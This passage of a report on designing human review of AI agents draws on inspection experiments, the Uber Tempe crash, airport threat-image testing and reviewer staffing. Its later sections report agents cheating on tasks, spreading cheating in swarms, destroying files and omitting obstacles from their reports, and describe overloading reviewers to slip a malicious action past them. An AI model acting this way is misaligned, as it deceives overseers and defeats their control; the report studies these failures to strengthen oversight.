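The second inspectors searched for less time than the first and wrongly marked far fewer things. They found about as many of the missed targets as people working alone, so this experiment doesn't show that seeing a partner's verdict made them worse at the job. But with about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest decline.

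Other experiments found larger effects. Cymek describes one in which people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Those who could see a reliable partner's verdicts did much less checking, while those who couldn't did not cut back. In another, people checking a document spent less time and missed more errors if a highly reliable person had already reviewed it, but not if the first reviewer was less reliable. These results suggest that people reviewing an agent's work are most likely to miss errors when they do it between other tasks and after a colleague they respect.

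Hiding the first verdict is therefore a sensible precaution, and it takes little effort. Showing it later may also help. The first inspectors in the second experiment knew their partner would see their marks, and they spent the longest on each image, although the difference from people working alone narrowly missed statistical significance. A company could keep the two reviews separate until both people have decided, then show each person the other's findings.

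### A robot as the first inspector

When a company runs an automated check before human review, the human becomes the second inspector. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested how this affects the human's work. They had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults. About half worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with the defects already marked.

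The robot's marks were perfect for the first 240 boards, but it missed five defects in the last 80. On average, people working alone found 4.2 of these five, and people working after the robot found 3.3.

The groups' work was otherwise similar. Both uncovered about the same area of each board, took about the same time, and said they had put in a lot of effort, felt responsible and done a very good job. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, an employer can't detect the drop in attention by recording which files a reviewer opened or by asking whether they were careful.

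The experiment is small, and the difference would not be significant on the more usual two-sided test. The result could also come from people missing more when targets are rare, rather than from loafing. The people working alone had been finding defects all along, while those working in a team had seen 240 boards without an unmarked defect.

Even so, the robot and the person together did much better than either alone. The robot missed five of 96 defects, and an average of 1.7 got past both. That is about twice the 0.8 or so that designers would have predicted from testing people on their own, because people detected fewer defects when working with the robot.

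### Accountable for what

Individual feedback restored the benefit of a second person in the 2018 experiment, which suggests that reviewers should answer for their own decisions. Which part of the task they answer for also matters. In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people using an automated aid made fewer errors of automation bias if the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Holding people accountable for other parts of the task did not help.

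A reviewer whose job description is "responds to agent requests within one hour" is answerable for speed, and the quickest response is to approve. A better description is "decides correctly which requests to approve, and explains a sample of approvals and refusals each month", which gives the reviewer a reason to look at the evidence.

Accountability had less effect on professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran simulated flights with pilots used to computerised cockpits, and the accountability they imposed made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only when they looked back through the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots already answer for their flying at work, so an experimenter's instruction may have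 added little.

Wilkins notes in an Arizona State University thesis that there is little research on accountability in work with technology. The existing research supports holding reviewers accountable for accuracy, but adding that duty to an experienced reviewer's contract may change nothing. A manager who goes through some decisions with them each month is more likely to make a difference.

### The test car in Tempe

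On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported its investigation of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

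The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to avoid sudden stops for false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator, who was streaming a video on a phone, had spent 34 per cent of the drive looking down and looked up about one second before the car hit the woman. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to prevent the crash.

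Until the autumn before its fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, Uber put two people in each self-driving test car. The driver watched the road while the other person noted events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier, gave both jobs to the driver and used the spare staff to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this gave the driver more to do and removed a safeguard. The second person could have spotted a hazard, and their presence reminded the driver to watch the road.

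The crew experiments give some reason to doubt the first of these benefits, especially as the passenger was busy with a laptop. The second is more convincing, because a passenger who might miss a pedestrian in the dark would almost certainly notice a driver watching a video for half an hour. The NTSB does not compare cars with one and two operators, so nobody knows how much safer the second person made them.

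Uber also recorded its operators with a driver-facing camera, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their occasional checks found 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision and a lack of measures against complacency. The other contributing factors it listed included Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk.

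When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car again. It also added a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB said these changes began to address the failures of supervision. Pennsylvania, where Uber resumed, asked companies testing above 25 miles an hour to use either a second person or a driver with extra training. According to the NTSB, every company testing there used two people.

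### What the car industry advised

In November 2019 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, published guidance on choosing, training and supervising test drivers. AVSC (2019) recommends interviews and questionnaires to find people with a "safety mindset", who are interested in new technology but expect it to fail. It doesn't name a questionnaire that can identify such people, and the ones researchers have tried on other monitoring jobs predict little.

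AVSC recommends that training start with practice in ordinary and evasive driving, then cover what the system can't do. Next, instructors on a closed course give drivers situations beyond the system's abilities, or make parts of it fail, so that they learn to recognise trouble and take over. AVSC warns companies never to do this on public roads. It also recommends regular refresher courses, because drivers seldom use these skills in normal testing.

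For early testing, AVSC recommends at least two people in the car, each with clearly defined tasks, though any of them can raise a concern about anything. Dividing the tasks this way should reduce loafing, which is worse when people's contributions are identical and nobody can tell who did what. The guidance also bans personal phones while the car is driving itself, suggests a 15-minute break every two hours and calls for some form of attention monitoring. AVSC says monitoring may become more important as the system improves, since drivers have to stay alert for longer between failures.

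SAE, an engineering standards body, later included material from AVSC's guidance in its recommended practice, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles*. That shows the industry accepted the advice, but not that it works. AVSC drew on companies' experience and rules from other kinds of transport, and acknowledges that no definitive research exists on how long a test driver's shift should be. Practice in handling failures has the best support from other fields, because pilots lost the ability to diagnose unfamiliar faults sooner than they lost their hand-eye skills.

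### Reviewers who gain nothing from approval

Before the Tempe crash, Uber's head of operations also had the duties of a safety manager, so the person in charge of running the tests had to judge whether they were safe. Afterwards Uber set up a separate safety department and made its training and operational safety teams independent of the developers. This is role separation, in which the person who can stop the work gains nothing from letting it continue.

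Most people who review AI agents are in the opposite position. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user who wants the agent to finish a task is often also its overseer. In the earlier example of what a reviewer personally stands to lose, the reviewer was better off refusing only when more than 43 per cent sure the action was bad. Suppose approval also saves this reviewer an hour on their own work, whether or not the action turns out well. The threshold rises to 57 per cent, and the reviewer will now approve some actions they think are more likely bad than good.

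The information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals for their opinion on the greatest human risk to their AI safeguards. Automation bias was chosen by 34 per cent and misaligned incentives by 27 per cent, though the survey did not measure either risk. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* quotes Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer, who expects people to defer to the AI if their employer rewards them for speed.

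The evidence for role separation is this reasoning about incentives, together with cases such as Uber's. The NTSB thought that Uber's organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit, but it was judging plans that Uber did not expect to complete until 2024. Separation also has drawbacks. A reviewer from outside the project knows less about the work and so may miss problems. A reviewer who gains nothing from approval but takes the blame for harm will refuse too much.

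In his advice to bankers, Patrick Hall of George Washington University's business school says people stay attentive when they feel that the AI is helping them with their own work and that their approval is critical to it. This is compatible with separated roles if the reviewer is responsible for the quality of the decisions but has no stake in how many actions go through. A company that can't spare a separate reviewer can still arrange this, for example by leaving output targets out of the reviewer's bonus.

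### The appointed sceptic

In the same article, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends that banks appoint a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for errors that reviewers have missed. Coney also suggests rotating reviews among teams and occasionally bringing in outside experts, because people unfamiliar with a system are less likely to be complacent about it.

Appointing a sceptic makes objecting part of someone's job. Colleagues may see another reviewer as difficult for holding up their work, but they can't reasonably complain when the sceptic does it. This should make refusing personally easier, even when it means contradicting a superior. However, the article cites no test of the idea, and it could fail in several ways.

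One danger is that colleagues stop listening to the sceptic. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 actions are bad, and the sceptic objects to 80 per cent of the bad ones and 20 per cent of the good ones. The sceptic will be right 16 times and wrong 196 times. With about 12 wrong objections for every right one, people will start to treat "the sceptic has concerns" as a formality. They can also dismiss any objection because the sceptic is paid to make it.

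The sceptic may stop thinking, too. Someone who has to object every week will find a few objections that fit any work, such as asking whether the agent considered unusual cases. These require no knowledge of the work and rarely start an argument. The other reviewers may also check less because doubting is someone else's job, which would be social loafing again.

A company can discourage rote objections by asking the sceptic for testable predictions. "A $40 charge and a $40 refund will leave a total of $40" takes a minute to test, and if the sceptic is right, the code has to change. A general question such as "Have we thought about refunds?" is easier to dismiss. The company should also record which objections led to a correction. If none did in a month, it is more likely that the sceptic was repeating stock phrases or that nobody was acting on the objections than that the agent made no mistakes.

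## Testing reviewers with planted errors

A manager can't tell from an approval log whether reviewers still catch an agent's bad actions. Reviewer C from the earlier example refused 34 of an agent's 1,000 actions, including 14 of the 20 bad ones. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions every month, and C later refuses only 27 in a month. The agent may have improved, so that only 10 actions are bad and C still catches 70 per cent of them. Or the agent may be no better, and C now catches only 35 per cent. In both cases C refuses seven bad actions and 20 good ones, but three bad actions a month get through in the first case and 13 in the second.

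To tell these apart, someone has to know which actions were bad. An employer can arrange this by planting known errors in the review queue to see whether the reviewer catches them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend testing people who oversee AI agents this way, and call the planted errors "canaries". The principle is older than airport security, according to Schwaninger and Wales, who cite a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Airports now plant errors on a huge scale.

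### How to plant an error

Many airports use threat image projection, software that adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray images of some passengers' bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that airports usually do this to 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the X-ray image again without it, because the bag could still contain a real weapon. A screener who misses the fictional item also gets a message, according to *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005).

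A company could do much the same with an agent's work. The most realistic errors to plant are the agent's own past mistakes, especially those that a reviewer approved and someone discovered later. The company should change the details so nobody recognises them, and leave out errors its automated checks would stop, since those never reach a reviewer. A colleague should also confirm that a competent person could find each error from the information on the screen.

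Planting errors at a higher rate gives faster results but wastes more of the reviewer's time. At a rate of 2 per cent, someone who answers 50 permission prompts a day meets one planted error a day, while someone who reviews five code changes a day meets one every two weeks.

A planted command could delete real files if a reviewer approved it, so the software has to block every planted action whatever the reviewer decides. It also has to keep planted code out of the version that other people use. It should then show the reviewer the agent's real action, which still needs a decision.

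Feedback should come straight after the decision and show what the error was. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them that nothing was projected. A reviewer who refuses a real action and learns that it was not planted could likewise assume it is safe, so the message should say that the refusal stands until someone has checked the action.

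The company also has to count false refusals, because a reviewer can catch every planted error by refusing everything. Hofer and Schwaninger found that cabin-baggage screeners raised the alarm on 0 to 19 per cent of bags with no projected threat. Some of those alarms were correct, because the bags contained real prohibited items. A system for checked baggage avoided this problem by also planting harmless bags, so that any alarm on one was false.

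Planting harmless actions works less well when false refusals are rare. A reviewer who wrongly refuses 2 per cent of good actions will refuse only about two of 100 harmless plants, too few for a useful estimate of that rate. Having a second person check the refusals of real actions takes less work. In the example above, that person would check about 34 refusals a month, about 20 of which will turn out to be needless.

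### Whether the scores reflect real detection

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79 per cent of 1,184 such tests. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had about 1.46 times the odds of finding the real item, which is equivalent to a chance of about 85 per cent instead of 79 per cent.

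This is good evidence that planted errors measure a real skill, since the covert tests used actual objects. But Buser and colleagues compared each test with projections from up to six months before or after it, so the result doesn't show that a score predicts later performance. They also cite an earlier study that found a correlation of 0.31 between the two kinds of test in one set of data and none in another.

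Baggage screeners did better on projected threats than on real ones. One reason may be that the software often puts a threat in a nearly empty bag, while a terrorist would probably choose a full one. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower when the researchers left out the simplest bags. A company that plants errors only in ten-line changes would overestimate how many its reviewers catch in 500-line ones. Scores on planted errors are therefore safer for comparing months or teams than for estimating how many real errors get through.

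Someone also has to use the test results. The US Congress's audit office (GAO, 2016) told the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to collect complete results from its projected threats and analyse them nationally. HSToday reports that the airports' data had been incomplete in every year the auditors examined, from 2009 to 2014. According to Defense Daily, a later audit found that TSA inspectors had used covert tests to identify nine security weaknesses since 2015 and submitted them to a formal process for fixing them. By September 2018, that process had resolved none of them.

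### Whether planting errors improves detection

Planted errors make bad actions more common, which should counteract reviewers' tendency to miss rare ones. If one real action in 500 is bad, planting errors at a rate of 2 per cent makes bad actions about 11 times as frequent.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search screens of letters for a rare target, such as a T among Ls. In some blocks, the researchers added extra screens that always contained a target and told the students afterwards where it was. With the added screens, the students found more of the targets on the ordinary screens, without raising more false alarms. In one of the four experiments, they found 75.6 per cent of these targets with the added screens and 68.0 per cent without them.

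The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students searched for both Ts and Os but every planted target was the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking showed that the students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often but didn't examine more of the screen, which may explain the result. So if a company plants only commands that delete databases, its reviewers may become quicker to notice those but no better at noticing a billing function that ignores refunds.

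Planting helped even when students got no feedback, so much of the benefit probably came from their expecting more targets. But it helped only with the letter planted most often unless students got feedback, which brought signs of improvement on the rarer letter too, so an employer has little reason to withhold it. Diaz and Hancock note in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance* that earlier research also found feedback helps people watching for rare signals, though nobody has established how.

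These experiments planted far more targets than a workplace could. The extra screens made up between a sixth and a quarter of the total, compared with 2.9 per cent of bags at the airport Buser and colleagues studied. Letters are also much simpler than weapons or code. The evidence from airports is thin. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But airports that buy new software may also improve their training, which could explain the rise. Planted errors are thus a well-supported way to measure reviewers' performance, but the case that they improve it is promising and still unproven outside the laboratory.

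### How many planted errors it takes

A score based on a few planted errors depends heavily on luck. If a reviewer's true catch rate is *p* and the company plants *n* errors, the usual 95 per cent margin is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For a true catch rate of 70 per cent, this gives:

| Planted errors | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±20 |
| 100 | ±9 |
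| 200 | ±6 |
| 400 | ±4.5 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many errors.

If ten reviewers each have a true catch rate of 70 per cent and are tested on 20 planted errors each, the best will typically score about 85 per cent and the worst about 55. A manager who praised the best and retrained the worst would be responding to chance. If reviewers had to score at least 60 per cent to avoid retraining, about one in nine of these reviewers would fail, while a reviewer who really catches only half of bad actions would pass about a quarter of the time. With 100 planted errors each, only about one in 80 of the 70-per-cent reviewers would fail.

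Twenty planted errors each measure the team much more precisely than any one reviewer, because ten reviewers make 200 decisions between them and the margin of error falls to about 6 points. A small company can learn within weeks whether its review process works, but may need months or years to learn whether a particular person reviews well. At one planted error every two weeks, a code reviewer would need about four years to reach 100. A single missed error is a reasonable cause for a short break, which causes little disruption, but not for judging someone who would miss three in ten anyway.

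Judging individuals also requires a test that separates them. Psychologists measure this by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Buser and colleagues cite the usual advice that a reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups, while decisions with consequences for an individual need at least 0.8. If a test has reliability *r*, then a test *k* times as long should have

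new reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The airport's data fitted this formula well. On average, a screener needed 125 projected threats for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9.

Those numbers rose as the screeners' scores improved. In the first half-year, 93 projected threats were enough to reach 0.7, but in the last half-year it took 189, because most screeners were by then catching nearly every threat, so their scores barely differed. They may have become more skilled or just learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images once the average catch rate approaches 90 per cent.

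Harder tests can distinguish good reviewers from weaker ones more reliably than longer tests can. Hofer and Schwaninger followed 333 screeners of cabin baggage for seven months and compared each person's catch rate on odd and even days. The correlation was only 0.33, because nearly everyone scored close to the maximum. Among 74 screeners of checked baggage, who saw more difficult images, the correlation reached 0.70 after one month. The two systems differed in other ways too, but a company whose reviewers all catch 95 per cent of its planted errors should make the errors harder before concluding that its reviewers are good.

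### What cheaper signals can add

Review time can be recorded for every decision with no extra effort. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approvals stay level, or that fail to rise when the agent's work gets more complex. The programming experiment suggests that a very short review is a warning sign. Longer reviews offer little reassurance, since the students who followed a robot inspector missed more defects without working any faster.

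Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, reasoning that someone who stops asking has probably stopped reviewing. Nobody has tested this on reviewers of agents. A reviewer may stop asking because they have learned to look up the answer in the files, which is better than trusting the agent's account. Counting how often reviewers open the original evidence would make more sense.

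In the American Banker article, Leigh Coney suggests asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they check an AI's work, since high confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency. Measuring accuracy requires planted errors or a careful audit of past decisions. Without that measurement, the programmers' high confidence in code whose defects they had missed would have seemed reassuring.

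The company can best use these signals to decide where to plant errors. If one team's review times halve in a month, the company can plant more errors in that team's queue to find out whether its reviewers have become more efficient or less careful.

### Choosing reviewers by questionnaire or by test

A personality questionnaire is even cheaper, and an employer can use it before hiring anyone, but even a good one may explain little of the variation in reviewers' catch rates. A correlation of 0.34 would be a good result for a personality measure, and it would match the link between Python skill and repaired defects in the programming experiment. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation it explains, about 12 per cent. The other 88 per cent would come from everything else, including knowledge, workload and luck.

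The top half of candidates average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean on the questionnaire, so hiring only from them raises expected performance by 0.34 × 0.8, or about 0.27 standard deviations. If catch rates average 70 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points, the new reviewers would average just under 73 per cent. About 39 per cent of the rejected candidates would have performed better than the average applicant. Hiring only the top tenth would raise the expected catch rate to about 76 per cent, but would require ten candidates for every job.

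A work-sample test, in which candidates do part of the job, has a better record. Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger (2006) describe one for X-ray screeners that shows 256 black-and-white images of bags for four seconds each. Half contain a gun or a knife, which people can recognise without training, so the test measures how well they cope with crowded bags and awkward angles. Among 86 working screeners, scores correlated at 0.41 with detection of projected threats over 17 months. A second test, covering all kinds of prohibited items, correlated at 0.54.

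| Measure | Correlation with performance | Variation explained | Gain from hiring the top half, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak personality measure | 0.20 | 4% | 0.16 |
| Strong personality measure | 0.34 | 12% | 0.27 |
| Test with guns and knives only | 0.41 | 17% | 0.33 |
| Test with all prohibited items | 0.54 | 29% | 0.43 |

The second test partly measures what screeners learn on the job, so its higher correlation is weak evidence that it would help choose beginners. Both correlations also come from working screeners, and applicants might differ. On the other hand, scores on projected threats depend partly on luck, which makes any test look less predictive than it is.

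Hardmeier and colleagues then compared 101 screeners hired with the help of the first test to 453 hired without it. After about a year in the job, the newer group did better on the test of all prohibited items, even after the researchers adjusted for age and experience. But the researchers did not assign people to the two hiring methods at random, and the newer screeners averaged 35 years old while the others averaged 49. The outcome was also another computer test rather than performance at the checkpoint.

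*Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment* (Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe, 2018) found a similar link in the United States. TSA officers who did better on a 72-image tablet test were also faster and more accurate at real checkpoints.

An equivalent test for people who review agents' code would take much longer. At ten minutes each, judging 256 changes would take more than 40 hours. A realistic test might contain ten faulty changes and ten sound ones, which would give the catch rate a margin of error of about 28 points. Such a test could screen out reviewers who find almost nothing, but it would be too imprecise to rank the rest.

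### Objections to testing and screening

One objection is that planted errors teach reviewers to recognise planted errors rather than real ones. Airport screeners have reported recognising some projected threats because they looked artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues tested how much this matters by showing 600 real projected images to 83 screeners. In nearly one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it, and these threats were easier to find. But the researchers estimate that removing the flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent.

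Reviewers might recognize a planted change in an agent's queue because it has no linked task or is written in a different style. A company can check for this by giving reviewers a mix of planted errors and real ones found in audits, and asking which were planted. If they can tell, the planted errors need to be more realistic. Including real past errors in the tests also makes it harder for reviewers to pass by looking for signs of planting.

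Any score that affects people's pay or reputation will also change how they work. Mitchell and colleagues raise this problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If only catches count, reviewers will refuse too much. Scoring false refusals as well removes most of that incentive, because reviewers can then improve their scores only by telling good actions from bad ones more accurately. But scoring both doesn't stop colleagues from warning each other about the current planted errors, or a manager from choosing easy ones to make the team look good. Someone outside the team should therefore choose the errors and replace them often.

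Testing reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and employers may later discipline reviewers using data that was collected to support them. Coney recommends sharing the results with the whole team anonymously. Team scores also become reliable much sooner than individual ones, but nobody can tell from an anonymous score who needs help. A sensible compromise is to give each reviewer their own results privately and give managers only the team's. The company should also tell reviewers that it plants errors, as the airport did with its screeners. Secret tests would feel like a trap, and reviewers who expect planted errors have a reason to keep looking.

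Personality screening raises more serious fairness problems because it rejects people for what they are like rather than how they do the work. With a correlation of 0.34, many of the people it rejects would have been good reviewers. It can also be unlawful. In the United States, employers generally may not require a medical examination before making a job offer, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2005 that a personality test that can reveal mental illness was a medical examination. Work-sample tests are easier to defend because they obviously relate to the job, but they can also be unfair. A four-second time limit makes sense for a busy checkpoint, but in a test for code reviewers it could exclude slower readers who would have caught more errors on the job.

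## Staffing the review of AI agents

A company that can choose and test good reviewers still has to decide how many it needs. Suppose it runs 50 agents, and each takes 20 actions an hour that could do harm if they were wrong, such as editing a file or sending a message. A careful review takes 10.8 minutes, the average time programmers spent on tasks in which they repaired a hidden defect. The company keeps a quarter of each shift for breaks and unaided work. Then

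reviewers on duty = actions per hour × share sent to people × minutes per review ÷ (60 × 0.75)

| Share of actions sent to people | Reviews an hour | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 100 | 24 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 240 |

Checking every action would take almost five people per agent, and few companies would use agents if they needed that many reviewers. If the company checks 2 per cent of actions, each reviewer handles about four an hour, or 33 in an eight-hour shift. The company has to employ more people than the table shows, because staff take holidays and fall ill. If everyone is away for 15 per cent of working days, filling 4.8 posts takes about 5.6 employees. If the agents run day and night, the company needs about 20 posts, since a week has 168 hours and most people work about 40 of them.

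The time per review is the least certain figure. The programmers' 10.8 minutes included writing the repair, which a reviewer can leave to someone else. Deciding on a single command might take two minutes, and one person could then review 2 per cent of the actions. Reviewing a change of several hundred lines might take an hour, and the same 2 per cent would then need about 27 people. Setting aside a quarter of the shift for breaks and practice is also a guess, because no study described here has established the right amount.

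If a company sends more actions to the reviewers it already has, they have less time for each one. If 4.8 reviewers had to cover 10 per cent of the actions, they could spend about two minutes on each. The programmers who missed hidden defects spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the task.

### Why sending more actions to people can backfire

Turan models this problem in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026). The study uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. A language model acts as a guard, scoring each action's risk from 0 to 100 and sending everything above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity, *C* reviews. After that, their reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 per cent:

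reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − *C*))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches the minimum after 65 reviews. Dangerous actions get past the guard when it sends too few actions to the reviewer, but if it sends too many, the reviewer tires and lets dangerous ones through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the guard sends everything |
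|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from assuming reviewers tire in this way, and the study tested no people. The safest shares also don't apply to a working company, because 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous by Turan's own labels. Real reviewers are far from perfect even when fresh, as Anthropic's paid testers showed. The model gives a company a reason to treat reviewers' attention as limited, but it can't be used to estimate how much attention they have.

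An attacker could use up that budget deliberately by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In a simulation with a review capacity of 25, a guard that sent 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer let the malicious action through 40 per cent of the time after 50 harmless ones. A guard that sent 26 per cent didn't let it through until there were about 100 harmless actions. A company can protect its reviewers by making the agents wait when the queue grows, instead of expecting people to review faster.

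The guard also performed poorly on these hard cases. To stop every dangerous action, it had to send the reviewer nearly every safe one too. A company therefore can't set its guard to send 2 per cent of actions and assume those are the ones that need review.

People may disagree about which actions are right. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones. But if they disagree this much, a refusal that one person considers needless may seem correct to another, and the false refusal rate means little. The company should decide the right answers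 to a set of example cases before it starts scoring anyone.

### How the choice of agent changes the job

The number of bad actions depends heavily on which model runs the agents. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. A model cheats if it satisfies the scoring by taking a shortcut instead of doing the job properly, or by crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and that each model does every variant five times.

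The rates are per run, so applying them to the company with 50 agents requires two more assumptions. In the table, each agent is assumed to complete one run of 20 actions every hour, and a run with cheating is assumed to contain one bad action.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Bad actions an hour | Share of all actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.4 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 4 | 1 in 250 |
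| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 9.3 | 1 in 108 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 31.4 | 1 in 32 |

With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the agents would produce about 31 bad actions an hour, but the reviewers can review only 20 actions in that time. Even if a perfect guard sent them only bad actions and they caught 70 per cent, about 140 would get through in an eight-hour shift. With GPT-6.2 Astra and the same guard and reviewers, about one would get through per shift. Changing the model would therefore reduce missed bad actions more than any improvement in hiring or rest breaks could.

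If the company picked 2 per cent of GPT-6.2 Astra's actions at random for review, reviewers would see a bad one about once every 125 hours, and people tend to miss targets that rare. Random checks are still useful for finding what the guard misses, but they can't be the main defence.

A company's tasks may offer agents more or fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios. In its hacking tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in 14.1 per cent of GPT-5.4's runs and 9.1 per cent of Claude Opus 4.7's, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor could miss some cases. The company should measure how often agents cheat on its own work before deciding how many reviewers to assign.

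An average rate can also hide sudden peaks, because agents that work together copy each other's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Rejecting a cheat offered little protection, as 34 per cent of agents cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. So a reviewer who refuses an action should also be able to remove it from any record that other agents read, and to pause the whole group. Nobody has tested whether this stops the spread.

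### Choosing what people see

Most of what goes wrong with AI agents does little damage. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. A language model rated 79 per cent of them as negligible or minor, 17 per cent as significant and 3.4 per cent as severe, meaning that the harm was critical or irreversible. The reports are unverified, and people mostly post about incidents that surprised them, so these shares are only a rough guide. Still, they are a reason to reserve reviewers' time for actions that nobody can undo.

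In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. Among the reports that recorded whether the user could recover, 40 per cent involved permanent loss. The software practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed and surveyed were least willing to let an agent touch sensitive data, use special privileges, destroy anything or go beyond its task.

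Writing such boundaries down in advance isn't enough. Yan's experiment on supervising agents, described by Salerno and colleagues, compared three methods: users approving each action, a model reviewing each action, and users writing rules about which consequences to allow. The users' rules blocked less overreach than either other method. This is one of the few direct tests of how to organise the review of agents, and its results support judging serious actions individually, even if a rule decides which ones count as serious.

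Software can reduce how many decisions reviewers must make by making more actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without it, and users had to respond less often. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage stayed in the holding area, where a user could still reject it, but the experiment didn't measure whether people would notice it there. The file system also can't take back an email that an agent has sent or a password it has leaked.

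### Why the reviewer needs the raw record

Reviewers can't rely on an agent's own account of its work. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that in two tests the new models failed more often than an earlier model to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in its coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's summary that the models did about as well as the earlier one on most of its other alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, so a model that rarely cheats can still leave out something the reviewer needs to know.

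Suppose an agent has to reconcile a month of refunds but can't open the file for the last week. It totals the other three weeks and reports that the reconciliation is complete. The total in the report looks plausible, but a reviewer who opens the log will see that the agent tried and failed to read the last week's file.

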